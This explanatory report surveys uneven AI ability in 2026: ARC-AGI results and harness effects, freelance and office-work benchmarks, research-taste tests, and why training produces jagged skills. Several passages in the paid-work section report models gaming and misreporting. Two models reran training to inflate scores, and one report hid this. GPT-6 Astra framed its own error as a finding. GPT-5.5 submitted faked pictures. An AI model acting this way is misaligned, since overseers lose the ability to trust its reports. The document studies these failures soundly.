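
(h / a)²

up to a cap. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. In practice the testers stop it at about five times the human number, so any level it completes earns at least about 4%. Later levels count for more.

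### How people do

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten or so members of the public who tried each game finished it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one of them finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did. Across all 25, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average tester's score on these games at about 48%.

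The human scores for the older tests also need careful interpretation. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a blog post, points out that the 100% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard isn't any person's score, and calculates that the average tester solved at most about 53% of the puzzles used to rank AI models. The leaderboard's 98% for ARC-AGI-1 is one person's score, but 1,729 people recruited online averaged 64% on a public set of the puzzles.

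These averages may understate what people can do. The ARC-AGI-2 testers had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solution, so they could earn more by skipping hard puzzles to look for easier ones. Still, a model that scores 50% on either of the newer tests is roughly level with an ordinary tester.

### From 3% to 95.8%, and from under 1% to 100%

In spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. By December the best score ARC Prize had verified for a commercial model was 37.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November 2026, despite a prediction in the blog post on human baselines that no model would ever pass 95%. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the Astra result in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

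Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster. The table combines the foundation's launch results with later results from OpenAI, ARC Prize and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the company's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
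| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Reports in November had put Claude Fable 5.2 at 79%.

A model that completed every level at the slowest permitted pace would have scored about 4%, so slowness can't explain the scores at launch. Opus 4.6 must have failed to complete most levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels with the adapted setup, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model had figured out how a game worked, ARC Prize found, it usually played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after AI could finish the games.

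### What the setup changes

The software around a model, which developers call a harness, controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use. In July OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics, was bad at simple games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

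OpenAI changed both settings so that the system kept its reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with no change to the model. Many people took the test as proof of an enormous gap between humans and AI, but the new score was not far below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average tester.

GPT-6 Astra's results show the same pattern. On the standard setup, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. When it could keep its earlier reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting. The standard score therefore depends in large part on how well a model can write notes to continue from when it keeps nothing else.

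OpenAI's complaint is fair, since no human tester had to forget their reasoning after each move. But ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard setup. It gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with that. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

Some harnesses deserve much less credit. A team at Duke University built one while working with three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on yet another the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper raises the concern that a score like 97.1% partly measures the intelligence of the people who designed the harness.

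A label such as AGI should apply to the system, as long as the same software handles every task unchanged. OpenAI's two settings count as part of the system because the company uses them in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, and they contain no advice about puzzles. A harness with strategies for particular games doesn't count. The standard score is still useful as a description of the model, but someone deciding whether to rely on the product needs the score with OpenAI's settings.

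The choice has already affected public claims. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI announced the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. Inferring general intelligence from one family of games is a bigger problem with that announcement than the harness. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was impressed by the model but expected plenty of problems with open-ended tasks.

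### The case that unevenness is a passing stage

ARC-AGI-1 remained a hard test for about five years. Scores reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 within 20 months of its release, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six. If each weakness disappears faster than the last, a label that depends on today's weaknesses won't stay accurate for long. Progress on ARC-AGI-1 was the main reason the jaggedness index fell between the two Gemini models.

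The tests have become harder for people as well. A typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds, and a typical ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes about five minutes. Successful attempts at an ARC-AGI-3 game took a median of eight minutes, though a game has many levels, so the times aren't strictly comparable. The trend suggests that, for this kind of reasoning, designers are running out of tasks that people find easy and AI can't do.

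According to OpenAI, the models receive each frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game as text, so the test doesn't measure whether they can see. GPT-6.2 Astra can score 100% on it and still misread pictures in Humanity's First Exam.

A system that catches up with people in a weak area may still have uneven abilities. Between July and November, the leading models went from failing the games to beating typical players, but over the same months they also proved the Riemann hypothesis, so their strongest abilities improved along with their weakest.

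### The case that developers are closing tests, not gaps

The less flattering explanation is that companies train their models for famous tests. ARC-AGI-1 and 2 kept their official puzzles private, but these resembled the public ones. A developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, and train the model on the successful reasoning. The model would then have trained on almost every type of puzzle the test might include.

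The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The testers gave the model ARC puzzles as grids of numbers, with instructions that mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is the colour code the puzzles use. This is good evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material, though it can't show how much of the score came from it.

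Systems specialised for these puzzles can score highly on them. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 competition with 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24% for the previous year's winner. A model with only 76 million adjustable weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. That is close to the best commercial model's score on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, and a network that small is very unlikely to be a capable general assistant. So a respectable score on these puzzles doesn't require general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that Chollet's whole approach could end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

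High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to attribute to memorisation, because the private games work differently from the public ones. A company could still train on large numbers of invented games, and a score alone wouldn't show whether it had. But OpenAI got its jump in score by changing two settings, without any training. Part of that gap therefore came from how the testers ran the model, not from a missing ability.

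New weaknesses also appear, or old ones return. Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, has very high intelligence and very low wisdom. He says it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants, a fault he thought earlier models had overcome. He bases this judgement on his own impressions and other users' reactions, and no human baseline exists for it.

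### What would settle it

New gaps can't settle the matter, because the foundation looks for them. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes its target as the "residual gap" between AI and people, which it calls a moving target by definition. Low starting scores would therefore be weak evidence of how good the models are in general, as with future versions of Google's exam.

If models are learning to learn, each generation should do better on its first attempt at an unfamiliar test. So far there is little sign of this. Models scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2 soon after its release and below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch, although the ARC-AGI-3 score is partly due to the harness. These starting scores would be more informative if the designers chose the tasks without looking at how AI did on them.

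The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 will both be older than the test. If they match ordinary people on it straight away, using the same general software as before, targeted training is unlikely to explain the result. A low score would be harder to interpret, because most people may also find it hard to invent new ideas.

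Researchers could learn even more by designing two sets of games that are equally hard for people, publishing one with a leaderboard, and telling nobody about the other. They would give both sets to each new model for a year or two. If scores on both sets rose together, that would show that developers were improving a broader ability. If scores went from 1% to 100% on the published set but only reached 20% on the secret one, most of the apparent progress would have come from developers targeting the published games.

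The secret set would need some games of a different kind from the published ones, and the researchers would have to keep the harness fixed. They would also have to trust the companies, because the companies' computers would process every secret game.

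## Performance in paid work and research

OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and a score on a set of small games is only indirect evidence of how well a system would do a job. Several research groups have therefore tested AI on work that people do for a living.

### Consultants with and without GPT-4

The experiment that gave the "jagged technological frontier" its name tested people working with AI rather than AI alone. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. According to a later summary, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), the researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write instructions for it.

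Some of the consultants did 18 small tasks that lay inside the frontier, all steps in inventing and launching a product. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. The gain in quality was about 0.96 standard deviations, so if quality was normally distributed, a typical consultant with GPT-4 did better than about 83% of those without it.

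The others had to solve a business case by comparing a spreadsheet with interviews. The researchers had designed the case so that AI would get it wrong. Without GPT-4, 84.5% of the consultants got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it. Wrong answers were about 2.6 times as common in the first of those groups as among consultants without GPT-4, and about twice as common in the second.

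This result shows that professionals couldn't reliably tell when to ignore the AI. It doesn't show how often AI misled consultants in their normal work, because the researchers designed the case to make GPT-4 fail. The model is also long out of date. Harvard (2026), the university's look back at the experiment, shows that GPT-4 was already three years old when the journal *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026.

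### Freelance projects from start to finish

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can do a whole job alone. It uses 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, had already completed. The projects include architecture, product design, video production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

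An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Three people then compare the agent's work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's does and that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of attempts that succeed.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. GPT-5's rate was 1.7%, although it scored 57% on the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues measure. Across all the agents, evaluators judged 46% of deliverables to be of poor quality and 36% to be incomplete, and 18% had corrupted files. Typical failures included a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes and a house whose appearance changed from one picture to the next. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures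 to the agents' inability to check and correct their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building or playing a game. The few successes were mostly in audio editing, image generation, writing and code for interactive charts.

Scores have risen quickly since then. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July update, gives automation rates of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

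These gains come partly from a change in the test setup. In July the testers added a second agent that played a demanding client. It opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The limit was $150 per project for Fable 5, which costs more per word processed, and $50 for the other models. Some of Fable 5's lead may therefore come from its larger budget.

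A rate of 41.3% is still below the "most" in OpenAI's definition, though the projects represent the economy only roughly. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to a client or belonging to a team, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI could do most remote jobs. The result also depends on whether projects are counted equally or weighted by price. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value.

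In another respect, the index is harsh, because its standard is a finished project that a professional was willing to sell as a sample of past work. A second freelancer given the same brief might not always match it either, so a human score on this test could also be below 100%.

### Work that is two-thirds right

Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded each result against a list of what Epoch AI expects from an employee. The best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it.

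The mistakes were often ones of judgement. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set their output length limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. When Hong and colleagues asked Fable 5.1 for a chart in Epoch AI's style, it included too much information, even though they had given it many examples.

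Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six newer models in November and found that none met the standard for employees either. Two of them, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capability.

Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates it. Dropping it is sensible for a test of what remains to be automated, but the average therefore leaves out a success.

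### How one weak step can hold back a whole job

In *The Shape of AI*, an essay in his newsletter One Useful Thing, Mollick argues that a system works only as well as its worst component. He uses these bottlenecks to explain how a very capable system can still fail to take over a job.

Suppose that a job has ten steps, all of which must succeed. An AI system succeeds at nine of them 99% of the time and at the tenth 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of completing the job is

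0.99⁹ × 0.30 ≈ 0.27

Raising the weak step to 95% changes this to

0.99⁹ × 0.95 ≈ 0.87

The table compares these two systems with two others.

| Success rate at each step | Average over the steps | Chance of completing the job |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at 99%, one at 30% | 92.1% | 27% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 30% | 93.0% | 30% |
| All ten at 92.1% | 92.1% | 44% |
| Nine at 99%, one at 95% | 98.6% | 87% |

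Perfecting the nine strong steps would raise the completion rate by only three percentage points. Fixing the weak one would more than triple the number of completed jobs, although the average over the steps would rise by less than seven points. Unevenness itself reduces the number of completed jobs, since a system with the same average but equal ability at every step would complete 44% of them. This may partly explain why GPT-5 could get more than half marks for its abilities yet complete almost none of the freelance projects.

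The job's success rate rises in proportion to that of the weak step, so any sudden leap comes from how people use the system rather than from the formula itself. An employer who requires the system to complete the job 80% of the time won't use it until the weak step reaches about 88%. A second weak step can also hide progress. With two steps at 30% and eight at 99%, the system completes 8% of jobs. Raising one of the two to 95% brings this to 26%, and raising the other brings it to 83%, so the second improvement looks much larger than the first. If many jobs share the same weak step, they can become automatable at about the same time.

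Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for a single problem that holds back a whole technology. Mollick's example is presentation slides. Models had been able to summarise long documents well for over a year, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. The quality of the slides jumped when Google's Nano Banana Pro made images with legible text that were good enough to serve as complete slides.

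The Remote Labor Index may have followed a similar course. In 2025, every agent failed at least 97% of the projects, but evaluators who compared the agents with one another found that newer models generally came closer to acceptable work. The automation rate barely showed this progress. Its later rise could also have come from improvement at every step, and nobody has published the step-by-step success rates needed to tell which explanation is right.

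The calculation assumes that a failed step ruins the job. If the system could recognise a failure at the weak step and try up to three times, it would get through that step 66% of the time and complete 60% of the jobs. The demanding second agent in the July tests works this way, but it helps only when it recognises bad work. 新智元 reports that when AI judges replaced the human ones, they credited GPT-5.5 with almost three times its real success rate. In one project GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could tell they were fake only by opening the model.

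AI can be held up by things other than a lack of ability. Mollick describes a study in which GPT-4.1, with the right software and instructions, reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, which are thorough summaries of medical research. It did about 12 years' worth of work in two days and was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data, so a person had to handle those cases. Access to email might solve that problem, but researchers running a clinical trial would still have to recruit patients and wait for the outcomes, even if a very capable AI had designed the drug.

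### Inventing a method and choosing experiments

Research is also a job with many steps. The mathematical results of 2026 show what AI can do when someone has stated the problem precisely and a program can check the answer, but other research often has neither advantage.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a new way to train language models. Epoch AI judged the models against a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't seen the paper on that method. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips, no internet access and a strong existing method to improve on.

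GPT-5.6 Sol's method produced 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye estimate 15% after adjusting for the slowdown, and the gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models also misrepresented their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their written reasoning indicated that this would inflate the scores. Sol's report didn't mention the repeats. A company using such a system would therefore need a person to check every result, which would take up part of the time the system saved.

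The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 couldn't match the human paper's results either, though they had probably seen the paper in training, so the difficulty wasn't only in having the idea. But this is a single method, and Epoch AI chose it because it had worked. Most human researchers who tried to invent a training method would probably fall short of a published success too.

A narrower test had nearly the opposite result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight problems in AI research. Each model or expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI programmer wrote the code for everyone. At least two experts attempted each problem, and their best attempt became the human baseline.

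The main measure was the computing time needed to reach a given result. If an expert needs 20 hours and a model needs 10, the model's score is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert. So it was probably better than the best of a few experts at choosing experiments, though by an uncertain margin. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their quick feedback and easily checked results. Because they supplied the problems, the test did not cover choosing what to work on, which is one of the hardest parts of research.

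### Judging which ideas are worth pursuing

Nobody can quickly check whether a research proposal is good, so Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, used the opinions of experienced researchers. The researchers scored proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the researchers strongly preferred one proposal, and tested whether models preferred the same one. Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human researcher.

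A model that guessed would score 50%. With only 92 pairs, the 95% interval around Fable 5's score runs from about 50% to 70%, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. A reader of the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the researchers and the model both had too little basis for their judgements. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the model wrote little and couldn't search the web. The test may therefore measure first impressions more than considered judgement.

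Two tests of models' own ideas found different weaknesses. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI proposals, based on research up to 2025, with what people in the same fields published in 2026. The models took up similar problems and general methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. This mismatch alone proves little, since an original proposal would also differ from published work. But experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no human paper.

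In political science, by contrast, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Both findings can be right because the two papers use different standards. *IdeaTaste* measures whether a model chooses problems typical of its field, and a model can do that without choosing better problems than an outstanding scholar would.

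### The AI Security Institute's list of limitations

The UK's AI Security Institute interviewed experts about what prevents AI from automating most cognitive work. Its *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* describes six limitations. AI struggles with tasks whose results are hard to check, tasks that take people a long time, and messy environments with other people and unexpected obstacles. It also makes confident mistakes, doesn't learn well on the job and rarely has original insights. Most of the experts believed that larger language models could lead to AGI, so the list doesn't represent the views of people who think the whole approach is wrong.

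Some items have held up better than others. The difference between *TasteVal* and *TASTE* fits the first, since the models did well where experiments gave quick answers and badly where only human opinion could provide an answer. GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its own pilot experiment fits the complaint about confident mistakes. The claim about original insight is out of date for mathematics, where AI has settled problems that people had failed to solve for decades, but the attempt to invent a training method suggests it still applies elsewhere.

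Task length now looks like a less general obstacle for AI. In programming, tasks that take people longer tend to be harder for AI, so AISI may have been right about that field when it wrote that people kept their advantage on tasks of more than a few hours. But 新智元 reports that this pattern did not hold across the more varied projects of the Remote Labor Index, where an agent might finish a long report and fail at a short animation.

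These limitations affect automation in the same way as the steps in the ten-step job. A vending business needs someone to set prices, deal with customers, remember what sold and notice when a plan has failed. AISI mentions an experiment in which Anthropic put Claude in charge of a vending machine and it didn't make a profit. A model that was excellent at only some of these tasks might still have lost money.

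### Cost, speed and people working with AI

The Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's office tasks are fairly direct tests of OpenAI's definition, because they require a system to finish valuable work by itself. But a success rate doesn't include cost. An agent could spend up to $150 on each project, and the median human price was $200, so an agent could succeed at one of the cheaper projects and still cost more than the freelancer. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate how much the total cost of the projects would fall if the cheapest successful worker, human or AI, did each one.

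Speed matters too. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) cites measurements on a different set of benchmarks, where Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. Forty-five minutes would be very fast for a project that takes a professional a day and a half, but much too slow for answering a customer on the phone.

The tests also count work that needs ten minutes of repairs as a failure, even though it could save a professional hours. In the ten-step job, a person who took over the weak step and succeeded at it 95% of the time would raise the overall success rate from 27% to 87% without any improvement in the AI. Mowshowitz similarly finds GPT-6.2 Astra highly useful when he can arrange the work so that it doesn't require wisdom. But the person has to know which step is weak, and many of the consultants who used GPT-4 didn't.

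Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, as researchers used the company's coding agent more. They also had more computing power, so the agent may account for only part of the increase. The tasks that resist automation will take up a growing share of their time. If AI did four-fifths of a researcher's work instantly, the researcher could work at most five times as fast, and any further gain would have to come from the remaining fifth.

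## Why training produces uneven ability

AI is strongest in mathematics and programming and weaker at work whose results are hard to check. Researchers attribute this to what the models were trained on, which tasks a computer can score automatically during training, and how little practice at one task helps with others. All three explanations could be true, but some have much better evidence than others.

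### What the training data contain

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that models become good at whatever they get to practise, so their uneven abilities mainly reflect their training data. Ability depends most on whether the data contain the task itself or only descriptions of it. Code on the internet is the product of programming, so a model that learns to predict code is learning to write it. For most other work, the internet has commentary and advice. Reed compares training on this material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games.

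Chess is also an example of how much the choice of training data can matter. According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, a summary of a 2026 talk, Karpathy attributes GPT-4's jump in chess ability over GPT-3.5 to the data OpenAI chose. If he is right, the improvement at chess is little evidence that GPT-4 was better at other games.

Reed offers few measurements, and he warns readers that his claims are bombastic. The explanation is easiest to test on a small model whose training data are fully known.

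### A model that solves hard puzzles and fails easy ones

The 15 puzzle has fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square on a four-by-four grid. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a language model from scratch to solve the puzzle.

He first invented a language with 17 tokens: one for each tile, one for the empty square and a full stop. Each sentence starts with 16 tokens that describe the board. Every token after that names the tile that moves, which is enough because a tile can only move into the empty square. The full stop means that the puzzle is solved. If the only thing wrong with a board is that tile 15 is one place too far to the right, the sentence is as follows, with □ for the empty square and a bar added to separate the board from the move:

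1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10 11 12 13 14 □ 15 | 15 .

Bhatia generated a million random puzzle boards, solved them with an ordinary algorithm, and trained a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, to predict the next token in the solutions, without giving it the rules. Before training, most of the model's moves were physically impossible. Afterwards it solved 2,998 out of 3,000 new random boards, and on 2,996 of them it made exactly the same moves as the algorithm. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has over ten trillion arrangements and it had trained on only about one in ten million.

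Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from being solved. It made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that was stuck. It failed in the same way on a board that was already solved, where it only had to produce a full stop. The model assigned more than 97% probability to its first wrong moves, so its confidence gave no sign of the errors.

The cause was that the training boards were chosen at random, and random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of being solved, so most training sets of a million boards would contain none. The model was nearly perfect on the kinds of boards common in training, but its accuracy fell sharply on easier ones.

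In one sense the easy position had appeared in training a million times, since every solution passes through a position one move from the end. But it always came after a long list of moves, and almost certainly never at the start of a sentence. The model had learned to continue the algorithm's solutions, which is different from learning what to do with any board.

The experiment shows that a gap in the data is enough to make a model's abilities jagged. It doesn't show that such gaps are why large models miscount mugs, since those models train on far more varied material. Their data plausibly has similar gaps, though, because people rarely write down what everyone knows. The summary of Karpathy's talk mentions models giving bad advice on whether to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. Few people would write down that the car has to be there too.

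Broad training data didn't make sliding puzzles easy for language models either. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four general models on the smaller 8-puzzle without letting them run code. Feedback on their mistakes improved some success rates, but many of the successful solutions were long.

### Rewards that a program can check

After a model has learned to predict text, developers can train it further with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as suitable subjects. In simplified form, training tries to maximise

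(share of answers that pass the check) − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance measures how much the model's probabilities have changed, and β controls how strongly training discourages such changes.

A fixed check is harder to fool than a network trained to imitate human ratings, but a program can still pass its tests without being correct. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would reject almost half of the repairs that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software.

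In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), Karpathy argues that models "spike" in ability near subjects with checkable answers. In an essay reposted by MarketNews, he adds that other abilities have to come from imitation or generalisation, which he describes as crossing one's fingers. According to AI寒武纪's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂*, a Chinese report of a later post, he also thinks companies concentrate on business software and cybersecurity because these are profitable, while casual conversation isn't.

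The main evidence for this explanation is that AI abilities peak where it predicts. Krakauer thought reasoning models had added a second dimension to test scores, which would also fit, though he had only four models from that period. But mathematics and code also have plenty of written examples, and code has paying customers, so we can't tell from the match alone how much the checks contribute.

Checkable answers can't fully explain uneven ability, because counting mugs has them too. A program could draw millions of pictures with a known number of mugs, or clocks set to a known time, and reward a model for correct answers, but developers would first have to decide that the skill was worth training. If models still miscount mugs or misread clocks, either developers haven't put much effort into such training or practice on drawings doesn't carry over well to photographs.

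Models have also improved at some work that is harder to check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, claims that every capability the company can measure has followed the same upward curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May. In 129 cases where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Anthropic's best model suggested a better next step than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

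A Claude model judged both sets of results, and Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. All the work was also close to programming, where checks are common. The results are therefore some evidence of progress beyond strictly checkable tasks, but they don't show that the same curve applies to negotiation or management. Anthropic says large gaps remain in choosing goals.

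### How far practice in one area helps in others

Uneven practice matters because getting better at mathematics does not reliably make a model better at other things. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested more than 20 reasoning models with downloadable weights and found that, for most of those that did well in mathematics, the gains did not transfer to other areas.

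The training method strongly affected how far the gains spread beyond mathematics. The researchers trained copies of the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, using only mathematics questions. One copy, trained to imitate worked solutions, improved somewhat at other kinds of reasoning but little outside reasoning. Another, trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for its own attempts, also improved at tasks that need little reasoning.

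*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning preserved a more balanced mix of skills than imitation, which sharply improved a few skills and pushed others below their starting level. But even with reinforcement learning, the gains outside mathematics were limited. Bhatia's model learned purely by imitation, so models trained by other methods may transfer what they learn better than its extreme failure suggests.

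Skills transfer more easily between similar tasks. In *Reasoning Gym* (2025), practice on some tasks improved performance on others in the same domain, including some the model had failed completely before. Practice on algorithmic puzzles also improved algebra and geometry. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) gives an example with less similar tasks. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was remarkably good at creative writing, although most of its reinforcement learning was on reasoning. Its other training could have taught it to write well, so this isn't a controlled test.

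*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) separated the effects of the subject a model practises and the kind of reward it gets. The reward came either from an automatic check or from a reward model, which is a network that scores answers by how good they seem. Practising ordinary chat with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as practising mathematics with an automatic check. But open-ended tasks needed a reward model, because with an automatic check their gains levelled off whatever subject the model practised.

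The models trained on chat improved at mathematics without checkable rewards, which weakens the idea that such rewards cause the peaks in mathematical ability. Reinforcement learning may have drawn out mathematical ability that the models already had from earlier training on text. However, these models were small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and the researchers turned off their extended reasoning. The much longer training behind the best models of 2026 may work differently.

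Reed wrote in May 2026 that he still hadn't seen compelling evidence that reinforcement learning would bring more than piecemeal progress. He pointed to Mechanize, a company that builds practice tasks for AI, where an engineer spends about a week on a task meant to fix a single observed failure. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, disagrees. He told Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, that developers already see reinforcement learning generalise in practice. He could imagine AI that was extremely good at everything in a benchmark but remained worse in the real world, though he thought this unlikely.

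The published experiments support a position between these views. They show real transfer between kinds of reasoning and less transfer elsewhere, though most of them used models that are small or old by today's standards. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, a 2025 article by Marcus in CACM, makes the strong claim that even reasoning models can't reliably go beyond their training on classic problems such as the Tower of Hanoi. The experiments count against this claim. Since that article appeared, AI has also proved theorems whose proofs can't have been in its training data, though it had surely trained on many other proofs.

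### Gaps that users can't see

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans studies what happens when an AI's knowledge is patchy and its users can't see where the gaps are. He represents tasks as points on a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer changes along the line as a random walk, so neighbouring tasks have similar answers and distant ones may not. The AI has the correct answer at randomly scattered points, and fills in the rest by drawing a straight line between the nearest two answers it has.

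If a task is at x, between known points a and b, the expected squared error is

(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. It peaks at 0.5 in a gap of length 2 and at 2 in a gap of length 8.

Users meet the long gaps more often than a simple average suggests. Gans imagines a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span they experience is

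0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8

When the known points are scattered at random, the gap around a task is on average exactly twice as long as the average gap. An evaluation that gives every gap the same weight therefore measures only half the error users experience.

This affects whether anyone should use the AI. Let λ be the number of known points per unit of length, and let q be the expected error at which an answer stops being worth using. The average error is 1/(3λ), so a user who can't tell which answers are reliable should adopt the AI only if

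q ≥ 1 / (3λ)

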